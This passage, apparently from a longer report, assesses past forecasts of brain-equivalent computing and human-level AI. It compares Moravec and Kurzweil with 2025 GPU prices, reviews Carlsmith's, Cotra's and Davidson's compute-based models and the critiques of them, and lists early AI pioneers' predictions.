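The close match is partly luck, because other reasonable ways of counting give very different answers. The table shows what roughly $2,000 bought at launch prices in January 2025.

| What is counted | Trillion per second | Share of Moravec's 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
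| Card alone, 32-bit operations, peak | 105 | 1.05 |
| The same, in instructions | 52 | 0.5 |
| The same operations, at 40% of peak | 42 | 0.4 |
| The same operations, with $1,000 of other computer parts | 70 | 0.7 |
| 16-bit operations, peak | 210 | 2 |
| 4-bit operations, peak | 1,676 | 17 |
| 4-bit operations, skipping zeros | 3,352 | 34 |
| Ordinary desktop processor, instructions | About 0.3 | 0.003 |

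Moravec counted instructions. Each of the card's small processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in a single instruction, and NVIDIA counts this as two operations, so the number of instructions is half the advertised figure.

He also meant general-purpose computers. A good desktop processor has about 16 cores running at 5 billion cycles per second. If each core completes four instructions per cycle, the processor does 320 billion instructions per second, or 320,000 MIPS, which is about 300 times too slow. Moravec treated the difference between general and specialised machines as important. He rated Deep Blue separately for chess and for other work, and thought a universal machine might need ten or more times the resources of a specialised one. Graphics chips fall between the two. People can program them for many jobs, but they are fast only when a job breaks up into thousands of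 identical calculations. He based his estimate on detecting edges in an image, which is that kind of job, so counting graphics chips seems consistent with his method. It is less clear whether the rest of the brain's work would suit them as well.

Precision is the number of binary digits, or bits, that the chip uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but coarser, and a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. AI programs still work surprisingly well at low precision, and their developers often use 16 bits or fewer. The last row before the desktop processor also assumes that half of the numbers are zeros in a regular pattern, so that the chip can skip them. The figure in that row and the 32-bit figure differ by a factor of 32, or five doublings, for the same card at the same price.

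Peak speed is the speed a chip would reach if every processor were always busy. Processors often wait for data, and 40% of peak is a good result for a large AI program. Moravec's prices were also for complete computers, and a graphics card needs the rest of a computer to run. At 40% of peak, a complete $3,000 computer executes 14 trillion instructions per second for each $2,000 of its price, which is a seventh of his target, or almost three doublings short.

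None of these figures includes electricity. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also leaves running costs out of its long-run series. The RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, and running it non-stop at that power costs about $750 a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. In less than three years, the electricity bill exceeds the card's launch price.

The forecast fails badly on memory. Moravec put the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes (100 terabytes), and the RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes. Reaching 100 terabytes would have taken over 3,000 of these cards and cost more than $6 million. Moravec wrote in 1998 that machines with too little memory for their speed "seem fast, but unnecessarily limited to small programs". A computer can hold more data in ordinary memory or on disk, but the graphics chip reaches that data far more slowly.

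Whether Moravec was right by 2025 depends mostly on whether a graphics card's arithmetic counts as equivalent to his instructions. On speed alone, the stricter counts move the date by only a few years, except the one for desktop processors. His memory requirement was not met under any reasonable count.

### Kurzweil's higher figure

Kurzweil set a much harder target. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he predicted 20,000 trillion calculations per second for $4,000 by 2019. The blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* compares this with an Apple iMac Pro running at about 3 billion operations per second, an unfair comparison because it counts only one operation per clock cycle. The post also mentions a version costing over $10,000 that could do 11 trillion operations per second, which was still 1,800 times too slow. Six years after the deadline, $4,000 in 1999 money (about $7,600 in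 January 2025) would have bought nearly four RTX 5090s at the launch price. Together they do about 400 trillion 32-bit operations per second, a fiftieth of the target.

His 2005 book lowered the estimate for the brain to 10,000 trillion, or 10^16. The main text has $1,000 buying this in about 2020, but the book's appendix, Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, puts it at "around the year 2023". The appendix uses a formula fitted to twentieth-century computers:

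calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula puts the year in an exponent inside another exponent, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. By the mid-2020s, the formula has computing power doubling every eleven months. It gives about 10^15 for 2020, a tenth of the main text's projection, and 10^16 for 2023.

A thousand dollars in 2005 was worth about $1,600 in January 2025. At the launch price of the RTX 5090 graphics card, $1,600 bought 84 trillion 32-bit operations per second, about 120 times fewer than projected. At the rates of improvement measured since 2006, closing this gap would take roughly 12 to 17 years. Kurzweil's own data show a similar shortfall. In an interview for Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, he gave the latest point on his chart, for 2023, as 130 billion calculations per second per constant dollar, or 1.3 × 10^14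 for $1,000. That is 77 times less than the formula predicted. The essay *Halfway to the Singularity* also puts the shortfall at two orders of magnitude.

Kurzweil's best defence is that his figures from 2000 onwards assumed the simple calculations made at the connections of a neural network, not ordinary arithmetic, as he explained in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He expected these calculations to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. Low-precision arithmetic is a fair modern equivalent, and it did turn out cheaper, but by less than he assumed. The RTX 5090 is 16 times faster with 4-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, or 32 times if it can skip zeros. Even counted this way, the computing power that $1,000 in 2005 money bought in 2025 was between a seventh and a quarter of his target.

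### How fast did price-performance improve?

Moravec observed computing per dollar doubling every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Researchers have measured this growth in several ways, and most of their results are slower than both rates. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, by the research group Epoch AI, covers 470 graphics chips from 2006 to 2021. Operations per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across all the chips, and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning.

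Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, fitted trends to chips released between 2007 and 2025. The speed of a chip at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, slightly faster than Moravec's 18 months. But launch prices rose by almost 15% a year, so speed per dollar grew by only 41% a year, doubling about every two years. For 32-bit arithmetic, speed per dollar grew by 31% a year. The prices are not adjusted for inflation, and adjusting them would make the growth in speed per dollar somewhat faster. Part of the 16-bit growth comes from the introduction of special circuits for 16-bit arithmetic. Earlier chips had none, so the researchers used their 32-bit speeds instead.

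More recent data show faster growth. Epoch AI divided the total computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From 2023 to 2025, the computing power a dollar bought grew about 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. The measure multiplies speed by the number of bits, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't count as an improvement. But three years is a short period, and the growth was uneven. Price-performance barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's newest generation. The uncertainty range for the doubling time, 1.4 to 2.3 years, includes Moravec's 18 months but not his 12.

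| Series | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 470 graphics chips | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, machine-learning chips | 2006–2021 | 2.1 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |
| Kurzweil's chart, leading machines | 1939–2023 | 1.6 years |

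The last row follows from the 20-quadrillion-fold gain that Kurzweil reports for his whole chart, which is 54 doublings in 84 years.

Moravec's target came within reach on time, even though progress slowed to a doubling every two years or more, because of a switch to a different kind of chip. After inflation, the RTX 5090 provides about 870,000 times as much computing power per dollar as his 1997 personal computer, which provided 119 MIPS per $1,000. That is almost 20 doublings in about 27 years, or one every 17 months, which is slower than the 12 months he gave for the late 1990s but fast enough for a date in the 2020s. If computers had improved since 1997 only at the pace Epoch AI found for graphics chips up to 2021, $1,000, adjusted for inflation, would have bought between 0.3 million and 1.2 million MIPS in 2025. The desktop processor in the first table is at the low end of this range.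 The switch to a different kind of chip accounts for the remaining factor of about 100 or more.

The switch away from ordinary processors supports Moravec's and Kurzweil's practice of tracking computing per dollar across technologies, because a forecaster who followed only ordinary processors would have missed it. It is also a reason for caution about extending the curve, since a switch of this kind happens only once. Gains from lower precision will run out too, because a chip that already works with 4-bit numbers can halve their length only twice more. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that such improvements can continue.

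Memory per dollar grew much more slowly in the same data, by 9% to 11% a year. At that pace, the 3,000-fold gap between the RTX 5090's memory and Moravec's requirement would take at least 70 years to close.

### The memory shortage of 2026

In 2026 consumers got less computing power for their money. Windows Central attributes the global memory chip shortage to AI firms, whose data centres use the same basic kinds of memory chip as personal computers. Asus and Gigabyte, which build graphics cards around NVIDIA's chips, raised their prices in January and again later in the year. They blamed the January increase on memory, according to The Next Web.

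The median price of an RTX 5090 reached $4,299 in June. By mid-September, ordinary stock had sold out online in the United States and the cheapest third-party offers were about $6,400, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*. Prices of other cards rose too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the lowest available prices in ten countries, reports a 35% increase in the three months to early November.

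At $6,400, the card costs 3.2 times its launch price, so $2,000 buys only about 33 trillion operations per second. The increase reverses 1.7 doublings in computing power per dollar, or about four years of progress at the rates measured up to 2021. NVIDIA had no faster consumer card, and in 2026 its *GeForce RTX 5090* product page still described this one as the most powerful it had ever made. Moravec's target was therefore met in January 2025 for anyone who could find the card at its official price, but was no longer met by the autumn of 2026. His forecast was for the 2020s, so prices still have three years to fall, or a better card could appear in that time.

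### Spending grew faster than price-performance

The recent growth in AI computing power came mostly from companies buying far more chips, whereas the forecasters had been waiting for computers to become cheap. According to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, spending on AI chips grew 16-fold in constant dollars, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The computing power that a dollar bought grew 2.5-fold over the same period, so the computing power sold per quarter grew 40-fold.

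The same happened with individual AI systems. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demands of large AI models double every six to ten months. With price-performance doubling every two years, developers must increase their spending per model roughly 1.6 to 2.8 times each year to keep up, unless they train models for longer or use the chips more efficiently.

As a result, the largest systems passed both estimates of the brain's speed well before a $1,000 machine reached even the lower one. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. That would take about a century at Moravec's estimate of 100 trillion operations per second, or about a year at Kurzweil's 10^16. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-3's successor, GPT-4, had cost more than $100 million to train. At the average prices Epoch AI found for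 early 2023, $100 million bought chips with a combined peak of about 3.5 × 10^18 16-bit operations per second, which is 35,000 times Moravec's estimate and 350 times Kurzweil's. These figures are for training; running a single copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips.

Moravec was right that a program could be trained once and copied into many robots, but he didn't consider what this meant for the budget when he argued against using a $20 million machine to imitate one person. A company that can sell the use of a trained model to millions of people can afford to spend far more on training than one person's work is worth.

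According to AI Impacts, Kurzweil assumed that the world's annual spending on computation would grow from $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2030. Spending on AI chips alone reached nearly $200 billion in 2025. But in Kurzweil's model, the extra money mainly speeds up the invention of better computers, and he still based his date for a brain-equivalent machine on how much computing $1,000 would buy.

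He also expected the world to produce at least 10^26 calculations per second of new computing power each year by the early 2030s. The AI chips sold in 2025 could together perform about 1.5 × 10^22 calculations per second at 16-bit precision, several thousand times less. If the computing power sold each year kept growing as it did from 2023 to 2025, it would reach his figure in about 2032. But most of that growth came from increased spending, and by then buyers would have to spend over $100 trillion a year on chips, about as much as the world economy produces.

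## Can the brain tell us how much computing human-level AI needs?

Computers passed the early estimates of the brain's speed years ago, but no human-level machine appeared. A computer's speed determines only whether it could run a finished mind, which developers must first produce by training a program. They run the program on an enormous number of examples and keep adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that its answers improve. The total number of operations this takes, called the training compute, is much larger than the number needed to run the trained program once. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites an image-recognition program that needs about 10^10 operations to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

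Moravec knew that training would need bigger machines, but he based his dates only on the speed needed to run a human-level AI. Between 2020 and 2023, three researchers at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive, tried to account for training too. Joseph Carlsmith estimated the brain's speed, Ajeya Cotra used his work to estimate how much computing training would need, and Tom Davidson added the effect of AI on its own development. Cotra's median forecast was about 2050. That now looks too late to most people who follow the subject, mainly because AI methods improved much faster than she had assumed.

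### How fast is a brain?

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how many operations per second would be enough to do what a brain does.

Carlsmith relied mostly on his "mechanistic method", which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's cells and connections in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on between 0.1 and 2 signals a second, for a total of 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals a second. The low end of the range assumes one operation per signal, or 10^13 operations per second, and the high end assumes a hundred, or about 10^17. Carlsmith found the whole range plausible, though some of the experts were more sceptical.

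The functional method takes the computing needed to imitate one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith gave this method less weight because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and because it is unclear how much computing it would take to imitate the retina fully. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells suggest higher estimates than Moravec's.

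Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, gives an upper limit on the brain's computation. A brain runs on about 20 watts, enough at body temperature to erase roughly 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot do more operations per second than that. The fourth method, which Carlsmith discussed only briefly, starts from how much information the parts of the brain send one another.

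Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance, given the right software. He saw a less than 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21. These are estimates of what would be enough, and a well-designed program might need far less because it doesn't have to work the way a brain does.

The range from 10^13 to 10^17 is a factor of 10,000, or a little over 13 doublings. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the two ends are about 27 years apart. Moravec's estimate, both of Bostrom's and the one in Kurzweil's 2005 book all lie within the range, so two decades of further neuroscience had not shown any of them to be wrong. In 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 already did 10^14 operations per second, and the billion-dollar supercomputer Fugaku did 4 × 10^17. But Carlsmith wrote that even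 if his best guesses were right, it would not follow that AI as capable as a brain was near.

### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much computing it would take to train a "transformative" AI with the methods of 2020. She defined this as AI with an economic effect on the order of raising world growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Such an AI might not match people at everything, so her forecast is not quite a forecast of human-level machine intelligence.

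Nobody knew the answer, so she made six guesses from facts about biology and called them anchors. Three of them use the same formula:

training compute = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the program performs to do as much thinking as a person does in one second (a "subjective second"). Cotra set F at about 10^16, ten times her central figure for the brain, to allow for engineers being less efficient designers than evolution. N is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters. She estimated that a program with this value of F would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

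H, the horizon, is how much experience the program must go through on each example before it gets feedback on how well it did. A program that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a company might have to wait a year. Because H multiplies everything else, a horizon a thousand times longer means training takes about a thousand times as much computation. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years plausible. Evolution selected people for abilities whose benefits take years to appear, such as learning a trade, and a program may need equally long practice to acquire them. But skills learned over minutes may carry over to longer tasks, and people can break long tasks into short ones or give feedback along the way. She split the range into short, medium and long horizons, with midpoints of about 32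 seconds, 9 hours and one year.

The other three anchors come from elsewhere in biology:

- A lifetime. A brain doing 10^15 operations per second does 10^24 in its first billion seconds, or 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, because AI learns much less efficiently than children do. GPT-3 had trained on as much text as a person could read in about a hundred lifetimes.
- The genome. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes of information. Perhaps a program needs only that many parameters, as long as it trains over horizons of years.
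- Evolution. Animals have had neurons for about 10^16 seconds. Cotra took the typical ancestor to be about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, with 10^21 of them alive at a time and each doing 10^4 operations per second. The product is 10^41.

She then gave each anchor a probability of being roughly right.

| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 methods | Weight | Assumed effect of better methods |
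|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | Halves every 3.5 years, up to 100-fold |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | Halves every 3 years, up to 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | Halves every 3 years, up to 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | Halves every 2 years, up to 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | Halves every 2 years, up to 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | Halves every 2 years, up to 100,000-fold |
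| None of these is enough | – | 10% | No transformative AI this century |

Her multiplication gives 10^27, but the lifetime figure is ten times higher because she ruled out some of the low values. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, with about 10^23 operations for around $1 million. She reasoned that if that much computing, or a few hundred times as much, could produce a transformative AI, some rich company would probably have done it already.

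Cotra acknowledged that the weights are judgements. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor or one requiring less computation would work, but could see how someone might put it at a third. The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude.

### From a number of operations to a date

To get a date from the table, Cotra needed to know when somebody could afford the training. That is the first year in which

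spending on one training run × operations per dollar ≥ training compute required

In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar (2023) uses a cost of $1 billion for the most expensive training run in 2025. Spending would then double about every two and a half years until it reached 1% of the output of the largest national economy. The price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and better methods would halve the amount of computing needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

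Under the medium-horizon anchor, for example, the requirement is 3 × 10^34 operations, which better methods would have reduced to about 5 × 10^33 by 2025. According to a figure from Cotra's 2022 update, a dollar would buy 3.8 × 10^18 operations that year, so $1 billion would buy 3.8 × 10^27. The requirement is 1.4 million times larger, a gap of just over 20 doublings. Spending contributes 0.4 doublings a year, cheaper hardware another 0.4 and better methods 0.5, for a total of 1.3. The gap therefore takes almost 16 years to close, until about 2041.

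The full model used a wide range of values for every anchor. According to Hadshar, it gave an 8% chance that the necessary computing would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra put her own median at 2050. The blogger Scott Alexander gives nearly the same result in his 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay *Biological Anchors*, with a 10% chance by 2031 and 50% by 2052.

Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022, partly because of hardware. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price, and developers kept their chips busy about half the time instead of a third. Together these changes make computing 6 to 14 times cheaper. At 1.3 doublings a year, that moves the date by only two or three years, so most of the ten-year change must have had other causes.

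Hadshar's article also shows how much the date depends on the forecaster. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. About 30 of them answered questions that matched some of Cotra's inputs. They expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years and the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years. Replacing Cotra's numbers with these, while keeping her anchors, moves the median from 2050 to about 2090. The difference in spending growth has the largest effect. The superforecasters did not endorse the 2090 date, and most expected transformative AI even later, if at all.

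### Davidson's feedback loop

Cotra's inputs did not depend on what AI could do in the meantime. Davidson added this in 2023. His report for Open Philanthropy combines hardware and methods in one quantity:

effective compute = software × physical compute

If better methods produce the same result with a tenth of the operations, each operation counts as ten. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defined its milestone as AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, which is closer to human-level machine intelligence than Cotra's milestone.

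In his model, AI first becomes able to do a small share of the economy's tasks. This attracts investment, and AI also starts to do some of the research on chips and methods. Both make effective compute grow faster, so the next systems can do a larger share of the tasks, and the cycle repeats. His central estimate was that AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all tasks as to do 20% of them. Astral Codex Ten reports that he expected the move from 20% to all tasks to take about three years, because growth speeds up along the way, and significantly superhuman AI to follow within another year.

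The feedback brought the median forward to the early 2040s. Davidson still relied on Cotra's work for the amount of computing needed, and his default was 10^36 operations using 2022 methods. He also assumed that methods would improve at about the same pace as she did.

### The growth they missed

In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's assumptions against Epoch AI's measurements. Alexander used Crox's comparison to examine Cotra's model in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). By his account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, but they ignored that developers would train each model for longer. Their largest error was expecting better methods to add about 30% a year, when the measured figure was 200%, a tripling. That error accounts for roughly three quarters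 of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude.

The time needed to close a gap is the number of orders of magnitude divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth. For a gap of twelve orders:

12 / log₁₀(3.6) = 21.6 years

12 / log₁₀(10.7) = 11.7 years

Crox's own figures differ even more, with about 2.5-fold growth expected in Davidson's model and 12-fold growth measured. The 2.5-fold figure agrees with the 1.3 doublings a year in the example above. Alexander's 3.6 is closer to the average that Cotra's numbers imply from 2020 onwards, because she expected a jump in spending before 2025. Epoch AI's figure for the growth of physical compute alone is also 3.6, which may be a coincidence.

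| Yearly growth in effective compute | Gap of 9 orders | Gap of 12 orders | Gap of 15 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 22.6 years | 30.2 years | 37.7 years |
| 3.6-fold | 16.2 years | 21.6 years | 27.0 years |
| 10.7-fold | 8.7 years | 11.7 years | 14.6 years |

As in Moravec's calculation, an error in the growth rate matters more than an error in the size of the gap. If computing grows 10.7-fold a year, a thousandfold error in the training requirement moves the date by only about three years.

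Cotra wrote in her report that she had spent the least effort on estimating how quickly the computing needed for a given task falls, the input that turned out to matter most. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition programs from 2012 to 2019. They found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with the requirement halving every two to three and a half years, because researchers can aim directly at a fixed test like matching AlexNet but not at such a vague goal.

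Halving every 16 months means a gain of 68% a year. Even if Cotra had used that figure unchanged, her estimate would have been far below 200%. Her adjustment accounts for a little under a third of the error in this input, and her choice of source accounts for the rest. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little left to gain, while later research found that methods improved up to ten times as fast on harder tasks.

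*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates that put the halving time for language models at six to eight months. One is a guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. It is less clear what the estimates measure. Part of the gain comes from better training data, and some improvements help only in very large models, so there may be no single rate for every task.

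A model that uses fixed numbers for its most uncertain inputs will also understate the uncertainty of its results. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made this criticism in 2022, when he also guessed that methods would improve faster than Cotra assumed. She had provided spreadsheets in which readers could change the inputs, but she gave under a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. That chance would have been higher if she had used a range of growth rates instead of one.

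### Is the comparison with biology any use?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the discussion forum LessWrong, objected to the whole approach in an essay that called biology-inspired forecasts "The Trick That Never Works". He had once tried something similar, with his 1996 calculation of a singularity in 2021. He distrusted the anchors, and he expected a new way of building AI to make them irrelevant. An engineer in 1900 couldn't build a working aeroplane with any amount of effort, and by 1920 it was routine. No calculation from the energy use of birds would have given the date. (The birds are an addition; Alexander, explaining the point, uses only the aeroplane.)

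Cotra's colleagues replied that the same method would also have given a date of about 2050 in earlier years, which they meant as a sign of stability. In Alexander's paraphrase, which the wiki page *Bio Anchors* quotes, Yudkowsky answers that two years before the end of the world somebody will publish another biological estimate putting AI thirty years away. A method that always gives the same date seems to ignore most of what researchers learn about AI, although a correct forecast of 2050 would also have stayed the same.

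Yudkowsky had a stronger argument that Cotra's forecast was too late. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, many clever people would spend those decades looking for better ones, and some would probably succeed. So AI would arrive earlier than Cotra forecast, either because existing methods worked sooner than she thought or because someone replaced them. Yudkowsky gave few dates himself, though he had made a half-serious bet at even odds on 2030.

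Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms of Cotra's report. He argued in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method can limit the range of reasonable dates without identifying the right one. This more modest claim is easier to support. By Cotra's figures, AlphaStar's whole training took less than a second's worth of evolution's computing, so it is hard to believe that engineers would need more computing than all of evolution used. The limits are still very wide, and Cotra left a 10% chance that even the upper limit was too low.

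The limits also depend on the growth rate as much as the median does. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 operations in 2020, it reaches the lifetime anchor in late 2024 and the evolution anchor in 2037. At 2.5-fold a year, it reaches them in 2031 and 2064. A policy-maker who used the limits from the slower rate to decide how soon to prepare would have been misled about both the earliest and the latest dates.

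In 2026, Alexander partly defended the model. He thought Cotra had been right that progress would be smooth and would come mainly from more effective compute, and that nothing on the scale of Yudkowsky's new paradigm had happened yet. He argued that the strange anchors hardly mattered, because the high and low ones cancel out and keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result.

A critic in the same debate replied that an estimate can't be defended by saying its errors cancel out. Suppose an economist forecasts 2.5% growth after averaging in a chance that the world ends and a chance that aliens arrive with free technology. The average may look sensible, but nobody should trust the judgement that produced it. The critic saw the use of nematodes as a similar warning sign, because the computing done by individual worms has no obvious bearing on how people came to be intelligent.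 Rough estimates work when each input is off by a factor of two or three, because some errors are high and others low, but they fail when an input has no connection with the answer.

The critic also thought a new paradigm had arrived. From late 2024, developers released "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so use much more computing to answer each question. Cotra's model doesn't count that computing. The critic cited estimates that GPT-5 took only two or three times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander considers the change too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. Another participant pointed out that long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring a person. Both may be right about the amount, but reasoning models show that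 forecasters needed to track more than training compute.

### Does the corrected date support the method?

Alexander writes that with Epoch AI's growth figures, Davidson's model gives about 2030, which matches what many forecasters now expect. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor gives almost the same answer. GPT-3 was eleven orders of magnitude short of the anchor's compute requirement in 2020, and at 10.7-fold growth a year the gap closes in 2031. This calculation combines her unchanged 2020 estimate of the requirement with growth that other people measured later, so nobody has adjusted the anchor to fit.

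One reason to treat the match as weak evidence is that Crox changed more than the growth rates. The new rates alone moved Davidson's date from about 2040 to late 2034. He got to 2030 by also cutting the training requirement from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, based on his estimate that the AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research. That estimate is a reasonable guess, but it replaces Cotra's biological figure with one from observing AI systems. With both changes the model gave late 2028, and his scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035, averaging 2030.

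Cotra's model needs a second correction. She capped the total gain from better methods at 1,000-fold for the medium-horizon anchor, and methods that triple in efficiency every year reach that cap in just over six years. Applying the cap moves the date from 2031 to about 2035.

It is also unclear which anchor the evidence favours. Cotra's horizon describes how a program trains, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. Alexander rules out the short horizon because AI systems have moved on from tasks that take people seconds to tasks that take hours, but these systems trained largely by predicting the next word, which has about the shortest horizon possible, and then practised on longer problems. If skills learned that way carry over to work lasting hours, as Cotra thought they might, the short-horizon anchor gains support, and its date at the measured growth rate is late 2027.

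The corrected date agrees with other forecasts, but no event has confirmed it, and some of those forecasts have the same origin. Daniel Kokotajlo, well known for forecasting early dates, recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changing each input to what he thought more likely, and getting a median of about 2030. A sceptic asked why anyone should think the numbers come before the intuition if the same spreadsheet can give 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. His recollection suggests that someone who judged the inputs well could have reached an early date in 2020, but someone could just as easily have reached the superforecasters' 2090.

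The record therefore supports using effective compute to track progress more strongly than it supports the comparison with the brain. Alexander could not tell whether the anchors had worked or Cotra had been lucky. The biological part of the model estimated how much more compute was needed, and at recent growth rates a wide range of such estimates gives dates within a few years of one another.

Those rates may not last. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and had reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion, while OpenAI's was growing threefold. Three more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic alone to about $2.5 trillion a year. If spending leveled off at the end of 2026, but hardware prices kept halving every two years and methods kept tripling in efficiency every year, effective compute would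 grow about 4.2-fold a year. The medium-horizon anchor would then give late 2033 instead of 2031, and the long-horizon anchor 2039 instead of 2034.

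## How accurate were predictions of human-level AI made since the 1950s?

The best-known predictions from the 1950s and 1960s that gave a date all failed, mostly by decades. People often cite them as a reason to distrust later dates such as 2030. But these predictions come from a few unusually confident pioneers, and an influential study of a larger collection of predictions contained a serious error.

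### What the pioneers predicted

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with an imitation game, later called the Turing test. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play it so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. No program could do this by 2000, but language models now can, more than twenty years later than he predicted.

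Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped to write one of the first programs that could prove theorems, set much closer deadlines. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published a talk that Simon had given in November 1957. It made four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes in full or in part:

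- "[W]ithin ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A good candidate came 29 years late, in 1996, when a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Simon said that a competent judge already found one computer's compositions "aesthetically interesting". This prediction is hard to mark right or wrong, because he didn't specify which critics, or how many, had to agree.
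- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about what such programs are like. Most still don't.

The talk's broadest claim had no deadline. Simon said that in "a visible future" machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

He did give a date for something similar a few years later, when he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date the prediction to 1965, and Timelines Wiki gives its deadline as 1985. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the early predictions for Open Philanthropy in 2016, traced it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980.

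Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level machines, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. But Simon was applying the economic principle of comparative advantage, by which people and machines each do the work they are relatively better at. This principle holds even when machines can do every job, so it doesn't weaken his claim about what machines would be able to do. In 1985 there was still a great deal of work that no machine could do.

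I. J. Good, a British mathematician and codebreaker, and Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, made most of the other well-known predictions. Muehlhauser collected the quotes.

| Year made | Forecaster | Prediction | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Good | "A really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" | "Within our lifetime" |
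| 1962 | Good | A machine that designs better machines, causing an "explosive development in science" | 1978 |
| 1965 | Good | An "ultraintelligent machine" | "More probable than not" by 2000 |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | "Within a generation" |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 |

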